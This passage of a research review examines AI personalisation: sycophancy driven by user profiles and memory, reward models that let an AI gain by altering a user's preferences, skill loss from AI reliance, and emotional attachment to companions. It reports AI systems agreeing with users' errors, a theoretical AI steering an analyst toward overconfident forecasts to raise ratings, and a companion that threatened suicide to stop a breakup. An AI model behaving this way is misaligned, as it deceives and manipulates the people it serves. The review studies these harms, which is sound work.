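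All three teams found that personal information moves most models towards the user in at least some situations, and that models differ enormously. The findings on advice conflict. Jain and colleagues and Kelley and Riedl both tested models on quarrels from the same Reddit forum. Profiles made three of Jain's models much less likely to mention any fault, but Kelley and Riedl found no change in how models assigned blame. Jain's profiles came from real conversations and included an instruction to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl used random traits and no instruction. The instruction is the most obvious explanation for the different results, but neither team tested it separately.

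The studies also differ on what happens when a model is given someone else's profile. In Kelley and Riedl's debates, a randomly assigned profile or demographic facts alone made models more open. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a mismatched profile had almost no effect. These results may be compatible, because a model can sound more accommodating without endorsing a mistake. The results for irrelevant text are harder to reconcile. It increased agreement in three of the models Jain tested, made no difference in Kelley and Riedl's test and slightly reduced agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test.

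### Changing what the operator wants

So far we have treated the operator's wishes as fixed. But an AI rewarded for pleasing someone can also succeed by changing what pleases them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this out mathematically. Normally a single reward function scores every action. In their version the score also depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods and which the AI's actions can alter. A system that learns from ratings or clicks as they arrive maximises roughly

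R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(aₙ, θₙ)

where aₜ is the AI's action at time t and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that time.

Suppose the assistant can send the analyst either careful forecasts with caveats or confident forecasts without them. At first the analyst rates careful forecasts 6 and confident ones 4. A month of confident forecasts would change the analyst's taste, and the analyst would then rate confident forecasts 10 and careful ones 2. A month of careful forecasts would not change the analyst's taste.

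| Month 1, month 2 | Ratings as given | Total | Total by the original taste | Total by the changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 6, 6 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Careful, confident | 6, 4 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Confident, careful | 4, 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Confident, confident | 4, 10 | 14 | 8 | 20 |

An AI that maximises its ratings will send confident forecasts in both months, losing 2 points in the first to gain 4 in the second. This can happen without anyone intending it. None of the ratings is false, because the analyst really does like the second month's forecasts.

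Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible states of mind and a switch between them that cannot be undone. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average rating after the switch than it ever could without switching, the AI's best strategy over a long enough period is always to make the switch.

One remedy is to score everything by the analyst's original taste, which here favours careful forecasts. If the analyst had started out preferring false confidence, however, the AI would work to preserve that preference. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", which is different from being locked in to a product. Collecting fresh ratings may not help, because by then the analyst may ask for more of the same. Scoring by the final taste is worse, because it rewards the AI for producing whichever taste is easiest to satisfy. An AI that considers only the current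 month would behave well in this example, but it would have reason to use clickbait, which pleases at once and disappoints later.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the AI may act only if the person would prefer the result to no action by the AI under every set of tastes they might have. If the analyst gets careful forecasts by default, this rule blocks every change in the example, even if the caveats are useless. The researchers compared eight objectives in all, and each either encouraged unwanted influence in some cases or was too cautious to be practical.

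This is a theory about what a perfect maximiser would do, illustrated with toy cases, and existing assistants don't perfectly maximise one person's ratings over several months. But there is some experimental evidence that agreement changes people. Kelley and Riedl cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people judge their own behaviour as more righteous and left them less willing to repair a quarrel. Such people would presumably welcome the next agreeable answer even more. The evidence doesn't show that any AI learned to change people in order to get better ratings. Personalisation would make that easier to learn, because it gives the AI repeated contact with the same person and a record of how they respond.

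### Who should set the limits?

If no formula can settle which influence is acceptable, people have to decide. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) listed the possible benefits and risks of personalisation for individuals. Many of the benefits have a matching risk.

| Possible benefit | Related risk |
|---|---|
| People get what they need with fewer prompts | They do unpaid work by supplying feedback |
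| Answers suit their needs and knowledge | They rely on the system too much |
| The AI respects their values | It reinforces their biases |
| They have more control over the AI | It puts them in categories they did not choose |
| The AI seems to understand them | They treat it as human and may form unhealthy attachments |

Loss of privacy is another risk. The article also lists possible benefits for society: better service to people whose dialects or disabilities current models handle badly, wider representation of different values, more public participation and higher productivity. The risks it lists for society are unequal access, political polarisation, malicious use, lost jobs and environmental harm.

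The article proposes three layers of limits, in which no layer may override the one above it. The law comes first and forbids some things whatever the user wants, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each provider sets its own limits, so one company might allow an assistant with far-right or far-left politics and another might not. Users decide everything else, such as reading level, style and what the assistant stores in memory.

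This scheme works reasonably well for harm to other people, but sycophancy mostly harms the person who receives it. It rarely breaks a law, so the decision falls to the provider, who has a commercial reason to please customers, or to the user, who is badly placed to notice it. The article gives memory as an example of a setting users could control freely with little risk to others. Two years later, Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles could sharply increase agreement. The scheme also leaves out the employer. An electricity company that buys power based on the analyst's forecasts has its own reason to insist on an assistant that objects, whatever the analyst prefers.

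### Personalising without the extra agreement

The most promising fix so far is to change what the memory records. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a related question later. They counted how often a model that could answer correctly by itself switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it saw only the notes made by Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science and medicine, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

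The notes tended to keep the user's belief and omit the assistant's correction. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this "memory-induced sycophancy", because the old belief can affect an answer even when the user hasn't mentioned it in the current conversation. With Mem0, the rate of sycophancy hardly changed with whether the assistant had originally supported or criticised the mistake, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake.

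Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and checked that each still allowed the model to recall ordinary facts.

| Version of the memory | Switched to the user's wrong moral answer | Correct on a separate recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's replies included | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replaced by a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

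A note that the analyst expects mild winters should also say that the assistant pointed out two recent cold ones. Summaries did best, but they are not ready to replace memory systems because the tested version could not reconcile a new summary with an old one. Including the assistant's replies often led the notes to attribute both the mistake and its correction to the user.

Another approach filters memories before the model sees them. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, used a classifier to keep, reword or drop each memory depending on the question. In four small open models, this reduced agreement with users' factual errors while keeping much of the benefit of memory. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across the whole test was 44.0% with the filter and 13.5% with all memories deleted. However, when a memory directly contradicted the evidence, the models still followed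 the memory at least 70% of the time. The filter also did not reliably beat the simpler method of labelling every memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user.

Operators can probably reduce inappropriate agreement by inviting objections. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, it averaged 34.2% when the user's message seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when it seemed open, although the messages may have differed in other ways too. Jain and colleagues suggest that software could detect sycophancy by comparing an answer with one produced without the user's context. The analyst can do this by hand for an important forecast by asking again with the memory switched off.

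### The charge of paternalism

Someone could object that an adult who wants an agreeable assistant should be allowed to have one. The 2024 article by Kirk and colleagues gives this some support. They count control over the AI as a benefit to users, and point out that without personalisation, a few developers and often fewer than 100 paid raters decide how everybody's assistant behaves.

The objection is strongest on questions of values. A religious user who wants advice that fits their faith has not made a mistake for the AI to correct. The objection is much weaker on factual matters. An analyst who is told that a forecast ignores Easter can still send it, but if the assistant says nothing because the analyst dislikes corrections, the analyst decides without knowing about the error.

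It is harder to say what respect requires when a person's wishes change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Refusing looks paternalistic, but it is what she originally asked for. The assistant could at least remind her of the earlier request before obeying the new one. An assistant built to maximise her satisfaction that evening might not do so.

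Kelley and Riedl suggest that personalisation should ideally change how an AI communicates but not its judgement. The analyst could then have a blunt or a gentle assistant and hear the same objections from either. They warn, though, that people may mistake a sympathetic, heavily hedged answer for agreement, so a gentle assistant would still have to state its objections plainly.

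## Does the human partner lose the ability to work alone?

An objection from the assistant is useful only if the analyst can judge whether it is right. That takes skill at forecasting, and an analyst who leaves most of the work to an AI may lose that skill or never develop it. In several experiments, people who had used AI did worse after it was taken away than people who had never had it. In others they did no worse, and sometimes better. The result seems to depend largely on how much of the thinking people did themselves while they had the AI.

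Nearly all this evidence concerns generic AI. None of the experiments below took away an assistant that had adapted to its user, so applying the results to personalised AI is an inference.

### What to compare

Suppose the analyst got 74 out of 100 forecasts right before using the assistant and gets 85 right with it. After a year, the assistant is unavailable for a while, and the analyst's score falls back to 74. A colleague who also started at 74 has spent the year forecasting without AI.

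| | At the start | A year later, with AI | A year later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 74 | 85 | 74 |
| Colleague who never had AI | 74 | – | 79 |

The analyst's 11-point drop measures only what the assistant was contributing. The five-point gap between the analyst and the colleague indicates dependence, even though the analyst has not become worse at anything.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, likewise separates the drop in performance when a tool is removed from the lasting effect of having used it. Trattner adds that a test of the lasting effect should use new problems and come after a delay, since otherwise it may measure memory for particular answers or an effect that soon wears off. Few experiments so far have included such a delay.

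### Three withdrawal experiments

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three. The control group did all 15 unaided. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

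The second experiment repeated this with some corrections, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. The table gives the results for the final problems, which nobody had AI for.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
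| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying from the AI. They excluded 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members.

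In the second experiment, everybody therefore started with three easy problems unaided, and the researchers used the results to exclude 41 people from each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and later took it away, so that both groups lost something. The gap shrank to six points. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the figures were 78% and 85%.

The losses were concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it this way. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, and someone who wanted to finish quickly might both ask for answers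 and skip problems.

Liu and colleagues suggest that after watching an AI solve problems in seconds, people find their own work more laborious. They may also miss the chance to discover what they can do. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the control group had just had more practice. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the effect might be short-lived.

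### Initial ability and later change

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured people's skill before and after they had access to help. They analysed data from 124 graduates, who solved puzzles by putting six objects into an order that satisfied five rules. Participants worked unaided for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which most could spend points on help, then unaided again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. The "AI" was a simulation that never made a mistake.

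The researchers estimated ability from accuracy and speed, and modelled the improvement as

change in ability = a + b × initial ability + c × share of time spent working alone

"Working alone" means the time before a person's first request on a puzzle, or the whole time if they made none. Almost everyone improved. Weaker people improved more (the coefficient b was negative), presumably because they had more room to. People who thought for longer before asking also improved more (c = 0.125), though the 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.246, only just excludes zero.

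When the researchers used the number of requests in the analysis instead of time spent working alone, the coefficient was almost exactly zero. Asking for help after a minute's thought may therefore be quite different from asking at once. But the researchers did not assign people to think for longer, so this could reflect the sort of person who does.

People who had asked for help also did worse without it than their assisted scores suggested. An employer who judged the analyst's forecasting skill by the assisted forecasts would likewise overestimate how well the analyst could forecast alone.

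### Doctors

During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

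That could mean missed cancers, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients, season or workload may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The researchers wrote only that exposure "might reduce" detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

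A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
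|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seemed to keep some of their gain, but it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after the removal. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex. The 95% interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely there, though a smaller one is possible. The two studies counted different growths, and neither had a group without AI. The software did not measurably help the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on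 it.

### Programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when they have AI help from the start. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster.

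The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This is worrying for anyone who expects people to supervise AI-written code.

The average combines people who used the assistant in very different ways. Four people had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two had it write the code, then asked it questions about that code, and averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach.

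Experiments like this are also hard to run. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The same problem could have made the effects measured in Liu's online experiments too large or too small.

### Results over months

Some of the largest losses appear in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months. It compared the change in students' results after they began using AI with the change among students who never used it. Within about six months, the AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their monthly closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. Their scores fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance exam, but the full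 effect took about two years to appear, presumably because those exams cover several years' work.

About 80% of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI was doing the work. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little.

Effects this large should be treated with caution. The fall in monthly exam scores, 1.4 standard deviations, would take an average student to about the 8th percentile. The effect is about half that size when measured against the spread of scores in a single subject, which is wider than the spread of scores averaged over subjects. The students self-reported when they had started using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the scores of AI users and non-users had moved in parallel beforehand, and that falls this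 large were extremely rare among non-users.

The evidence from professional work is more favourable. Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers access to AI for three months. Raters judged the drafting without knowing who had used AI, according to the trial's registry entry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. The newsletter The Signal reports that on a final task without AI, lawyers who had used it did 0.32 standard deviations better than the control group. The lasting gain was among senior lawyers, at 0.45 standard deviations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that juniors showed no average gain, but more of them did very well or very badly. The AI may have taught some juniors and done the work for others.

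Yao also cites a study of call-centre workers whose AI assistant sometimes broke down. During the outages, they still handled chats faster than they had before using it.

Results for adult students are also mixed. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain lasted mainly for people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost theirs.

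The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that law students who used AI early in a research task also did better later without it. But Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also used AI, as a final editor, so the experiment compared two ways of using AI.

### Never learned, faded or not trying

An analyst who produces a bad forecast of Easter demand without the assistant may never have learned the skill, because the assistant always did the forecasting. The analyst may also have learned it and forgotten, or may still have the skill but give up after five minutes because the assistant would have taken ten seconds. These three causes produce the same bad forecast but need different remedies.

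Shen and Tamkin's programmers did not know Trio beforehand, so theirs is a clear case of failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one. The Chinese students' falling scores probably also reflect lessons they never learned, so both groups would need teaching.

Some of the best evidence that skills fade without practice comes from aviation. Trattner cites work by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots in automated cockpits lose skills they rarely practise, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. Lack of practice may not explain the Polish colonoscopy result, because the doctors still did an average of 34 examinations each without AI in the three months afterwards. If the fall was real, they may have become less watchful because they were used to the software pointing things out.

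Reduced effort accounts for part of Liu's results. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so in the second experiment the extra skipping could explain up to three of the six points. Some people may also have tried less hard on the problems they did attempt. Paying for correct answers would help separate effort from ability. Wu and colleagues did this, and people with cheap access to help were still slower afterwards than people who had never had help, so lack of motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

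### When a lost skill does no harm

People often give up skills without regretting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose control of a minor task while keeping it over what matters more. An analyst who forgets how to seasonally adjust figures by hand can still decide what the forecast is for and how much risk the company should take.

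Yao is more exact, saying that losing a routine skill looks harmless if the AI is always available and reliable. Reliability may matter more than availability. Suppose the analyst makes 100 forecasts, the assistant is unavailable for one, and the analyst's unaided accuracy has fallen from 74% to 60%. On average, the outage adds 0.14 wrong forecasts. In the other 99, the assistant makes about ten mistakes. If the analyst used to catch half of them and now catches a fifth, about three more mistakes get through, some 20 times as many as the outage adds.

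A better AI makes fewer mistakes, but it also gives people less reason to look for them. Yao cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to it and stopped improving.

Close coupling makes both requirements stricter. The analyst can postpone a forecast for a day or ask a colleague, but the rider of a powered wheelchair has to take over at once if the steering assistance fails in a doorway. Continuous help also gives riders little practice steering alone and makes it hard for them to know how well they would do it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents than with chat assistants, because agent users do not have to work out what to ask.

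Personalisation also makes availability harder to guarantee. An operator can lose access to an assistant in several ways, including a change by the provider. If a generic assistant disappears, another can do much the same job, but a replacement for the analyst's assistant would have no record of what "the old model" means. An assistant that learns which tasks the analyst dislikes may also take over the ones the analyst most needs to practise, although no experiment here tested that.

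These concerns don't apply to helping people who had no skill to lose, such as the paralysed participant who could not complete the robotic-arm task without an AI copilot. A team can also let most of its members forget a skill if it keeps one person in practice.

### What reduces the loss

The best-supported remedy is for the AI to give hints and withhold the solution. Fan describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school maths students. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat assistant, some with a version that gave hints, and some without AI. The table compares each AI group with the group without AI.

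| Assistant | Score in practice | Score on a later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hints only | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

Both versions used the same model with different instructions, so other developers could do this with little effort. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but they produced no detectable gain on the exam, despite the large improvement during practice.

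Hints can also be too vague. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, also described by Fan, students given specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students given only prompts to reflect. Feedback that combined the two worked best. Students who revise don't necessarily learn, but beginners are unlikely to learn much from a hint they can't act on.

The person could instead do the task and have the AI comment on it. Fan reports that Kumar and colleagues tried this with 968 people practising empathic communication, and that the participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The analyst could make a forecast, then ask the assistant to criticise it.

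The evidence for penalising requests for help is weaker. In Wu's experiment, participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved correctly and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request.

| Group | Average requests | Gain in objects correctly placed per minute | Time per puzzle afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
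| Cheap help | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The gains fall in the expected order, but the difference between help that took few points and no help was significant only by a lenient standard (one-sided p < 0.10). The difference in speed is stronger evidence. People who had given up more points for help were significantly faster afterwards than people who had given up fewer, with similar accuracy. In an ordinary product, a short delay or a request for the user's own estimate might serve the same purpose, but this experiment tested only points.

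Casner's results on pilots indirectly support regular practice without the AI as a remedy for fading skills. But none of these studies randomly assigned AI users to practise without it, and the Polish doctors' detection fell even though they also did examinations without AI.

Yao's study of competitive programmers is hard to interpret. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site, and looked for patterns that suggest AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users with no recorded place in two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed these patterns more strongly improved slightly more slowly, gaining about 6% less than average. Among contestants, there was no significant link. Yao's preferred explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, select people who were already learning from AI. Another possibility is that preparing for a contest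 without AI made them practise properly.

Unaided tests show whether a skill remains, even if they do not preserve it. For one week a month, the analyst could forecast alone before seeing the assistant's figure, then record how accurate each forecast was. This would also show where the assistant is weaker than the analyst and improve the analyst's mental model of it.

A personalised assistant could go further by recording what the analyst can already do and offering only as much help as the analyst needs. But most of the AI users in Liu's study asked for answers when they could have asked for hints. An assistant that adapted to such choices would supply answers, so an analyst who wants to stay in practice would probably have to say so in the profile.

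## Does personalisation itself increase reliance and attachment?

Besides losing skills, someone who talks to the same assistant every evening may feel worse when it is unavailable, or may stop taking problems to friends. Personalisation is a plausible cause, because an AI that remembers people seems to care about them. But time alone might explain the attachment, since people have usually spent many hours with an AI that has learned a lot about them. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare personalised and generic versions that people use equally often.

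Memory by itself had little effect in two large randomised trials. But some users of companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, say being remembered is part of what attracted them.

### Five days of relationship advice

In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how people show affection. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version started afresh each day. The memory version had a growing summary of the person's earlier conversations in its prompt. The survey version had a summary of a long questionnaire about personality, life events and hobbies, which everyone had filled in beforehand.

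People felt closer to the chatbot over time, whichever version they used. In the control group, closeness rose by about 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Memory raised average closeness by only 0.025 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to +0.28. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose at about the same rate in all three groups.

The table gives differences from the control group in standard deviations.

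| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.17 (significant) | +0.10 |
| Comfort with asking chatbots for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Regret about sharing information | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.23 (significant) | −0.16 (significant) |

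The three significant results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Two of them point against the worry that personalisation increases reliance and attachment. Participants became more accepting of seeking advice from chatbots over the five days, but the increase was smaller among those with a personalised version.

The suggestions came from a test of overreliance on the last day. Participants listed uses for a paperclip, believing that plausible ones would earn them a bonus. An AI window offered 20 ideas, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. On average, people in the memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible ideas than the control group (p = 0.027), but accepting good suggestions is not overreliance.

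The test has weaknesses. One of the "impossible" uses was replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised paperclip can do. The ideas were also the same for everyone, so the test measured whether trust built in personal conversations carried over to an unrelated task. This differs from an analyst deciding whether to accept a forecast from an assistant that knows their work.

After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it already seems to know them. That cannot explain the memory group's reaction, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. A likelier cause is that both personalised versions had instructions to tailor their answers.

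Over the week, an automated count of personal statements also rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the difference between their overall averages (3.34 and 3.04) was not quite statistically significant. Participants did not report more intimate conversations, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more.

The most surprising result is that participants in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. In the survey group, comfort held steady for friends and experts, though only the difference for experts was clearly significant. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so replaces people more easily. But comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot recalled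 nothing. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show that talking to a chatbot caused the fall.

### Memory and manner over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a longer trial that varied the AI's memory separately from its manner. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They steered the model's activations to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal. They gave half the participants a version that had summaries of their earlier conversations. Half of all participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and the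 rest discussed UK politics.

The table shows how much each change moved people's ratings on a 100-point scale.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding | Memory instead of no memory |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 | Not significant |
| How likeable it is | +5.4 | Not significant |
| How helpful it is | Not significant | Not significant |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
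| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 | +4.5 |

A model's manner had far larger effects than its memory. Relationship-seeking models also made people sadder when each week's conversations ended (by 6.0 points), feel better understood (by 10.3) and become more interested in future AI companionship (by 5.8). Memory improved some measures of the relationship but made no detectable difference to wellbeing, and Kirk and colleagues describe its effects as mostly null.

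Participants whose AI had memory gave it an average of 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 among those whose AI had none. A friendly manner also made models without memory seem 13.2 points more personalised. Some people who think they grew close to an AI because it knew them may therefore have been responding to its tone.

Emotional conversations also raised reliance, by 8.6 points compared with political ones. Reliance here meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI or acting on what it said. A relationship-seeking manner in the AI raised it by only 2.7 points.

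Over the month, people's ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. This seems to contradict *Tailored to you*, which found that closeness grew. However, Kirk and colleagues took their first weekly measurement after five conversations, which is when the Google DeepMind study ended. Closeness may grow in the first week and fade later.

Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, even as the relationship-seeking models lost much of their appeal. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the AI less over time but grew sadder at parting from it. They estimated that a relationship-seeking manner would make one more person show these signs for every 23 exposed to it, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. These figures may be too high, because most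 of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the AI, and some of it may reflect the end of the study.

### Longer use and greater dependence

A third trial, often cited as evidence that chatbots create dependence, did not vary personalisation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this study by OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

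People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Daily use was most strongly associated with dependence, which was about 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale for each additional standard deviation of use. Average dependence was low, at 1.45 after the first week.

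But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone who is becoming lonelier may talk to ChatGPT more, so the association does not show that longer use caused the harm. The study also had no group without AI. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample, and those who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to drop out.

The randomised comparison of topics is better evidence. People assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent at the end than people who chose their own. This is hard to reconcile with the greater reliance on AI that Kirk and colleagues found after emotional conversations, but the two trials measured different things. Fang and colleagues asked about craving and distress, while Kirk and colleagues' questions on reliance included whether people had used the AI's information, which someone could do often without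 craving a chatbot's company.

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used data from the same participants to see whom they would rather talk to about personal issues.

| Topic of daily conversations | Change in preference for a human | Change in preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Freely chosen | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

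All three groups had daily conversations, so repeated use alone does not explain the shift. People who brought ChatGPT personal problems seem to have learned from doing so that it could handle them. The shift is in stated preferences, and nobody checked whether participants confided in people less. Shi and colleagues argue that much emotional use begins with a practical request, as when someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up describing a quarrel. An analyst who starts using the assistant only to forecast demand could therefore end up confiding in it.

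### Users who find it hard to leave

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Most used companion apps, but some used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. One woman who no longer needed her companion's support said that its farewell made her doubt whether to delete the app. When another participant tried to break up with a companion based on a mentally ill character from a book, the companion threatened suicide.

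Several participants connected their feelings to personalisation. One was touched when her companion brought up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier. The woman who hesitated over deleting the app said of her companion, "the more time I spent with her, the more she learned from me". Her account shows why interviews cannot settle whether personalisation itself increases attachment. The time she spent with the companion and its tailoring to her increased together, so neither she nor a researcher could tell which made her feel close to it.

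Memory can also push people away. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them about memory. Some valued a companion that resumed a shared activity where they had left off. But one was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had felt low two days before. Another asked for an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold ones. If a memory system has both good and bad effects in a trial, they could cancel out in the average.

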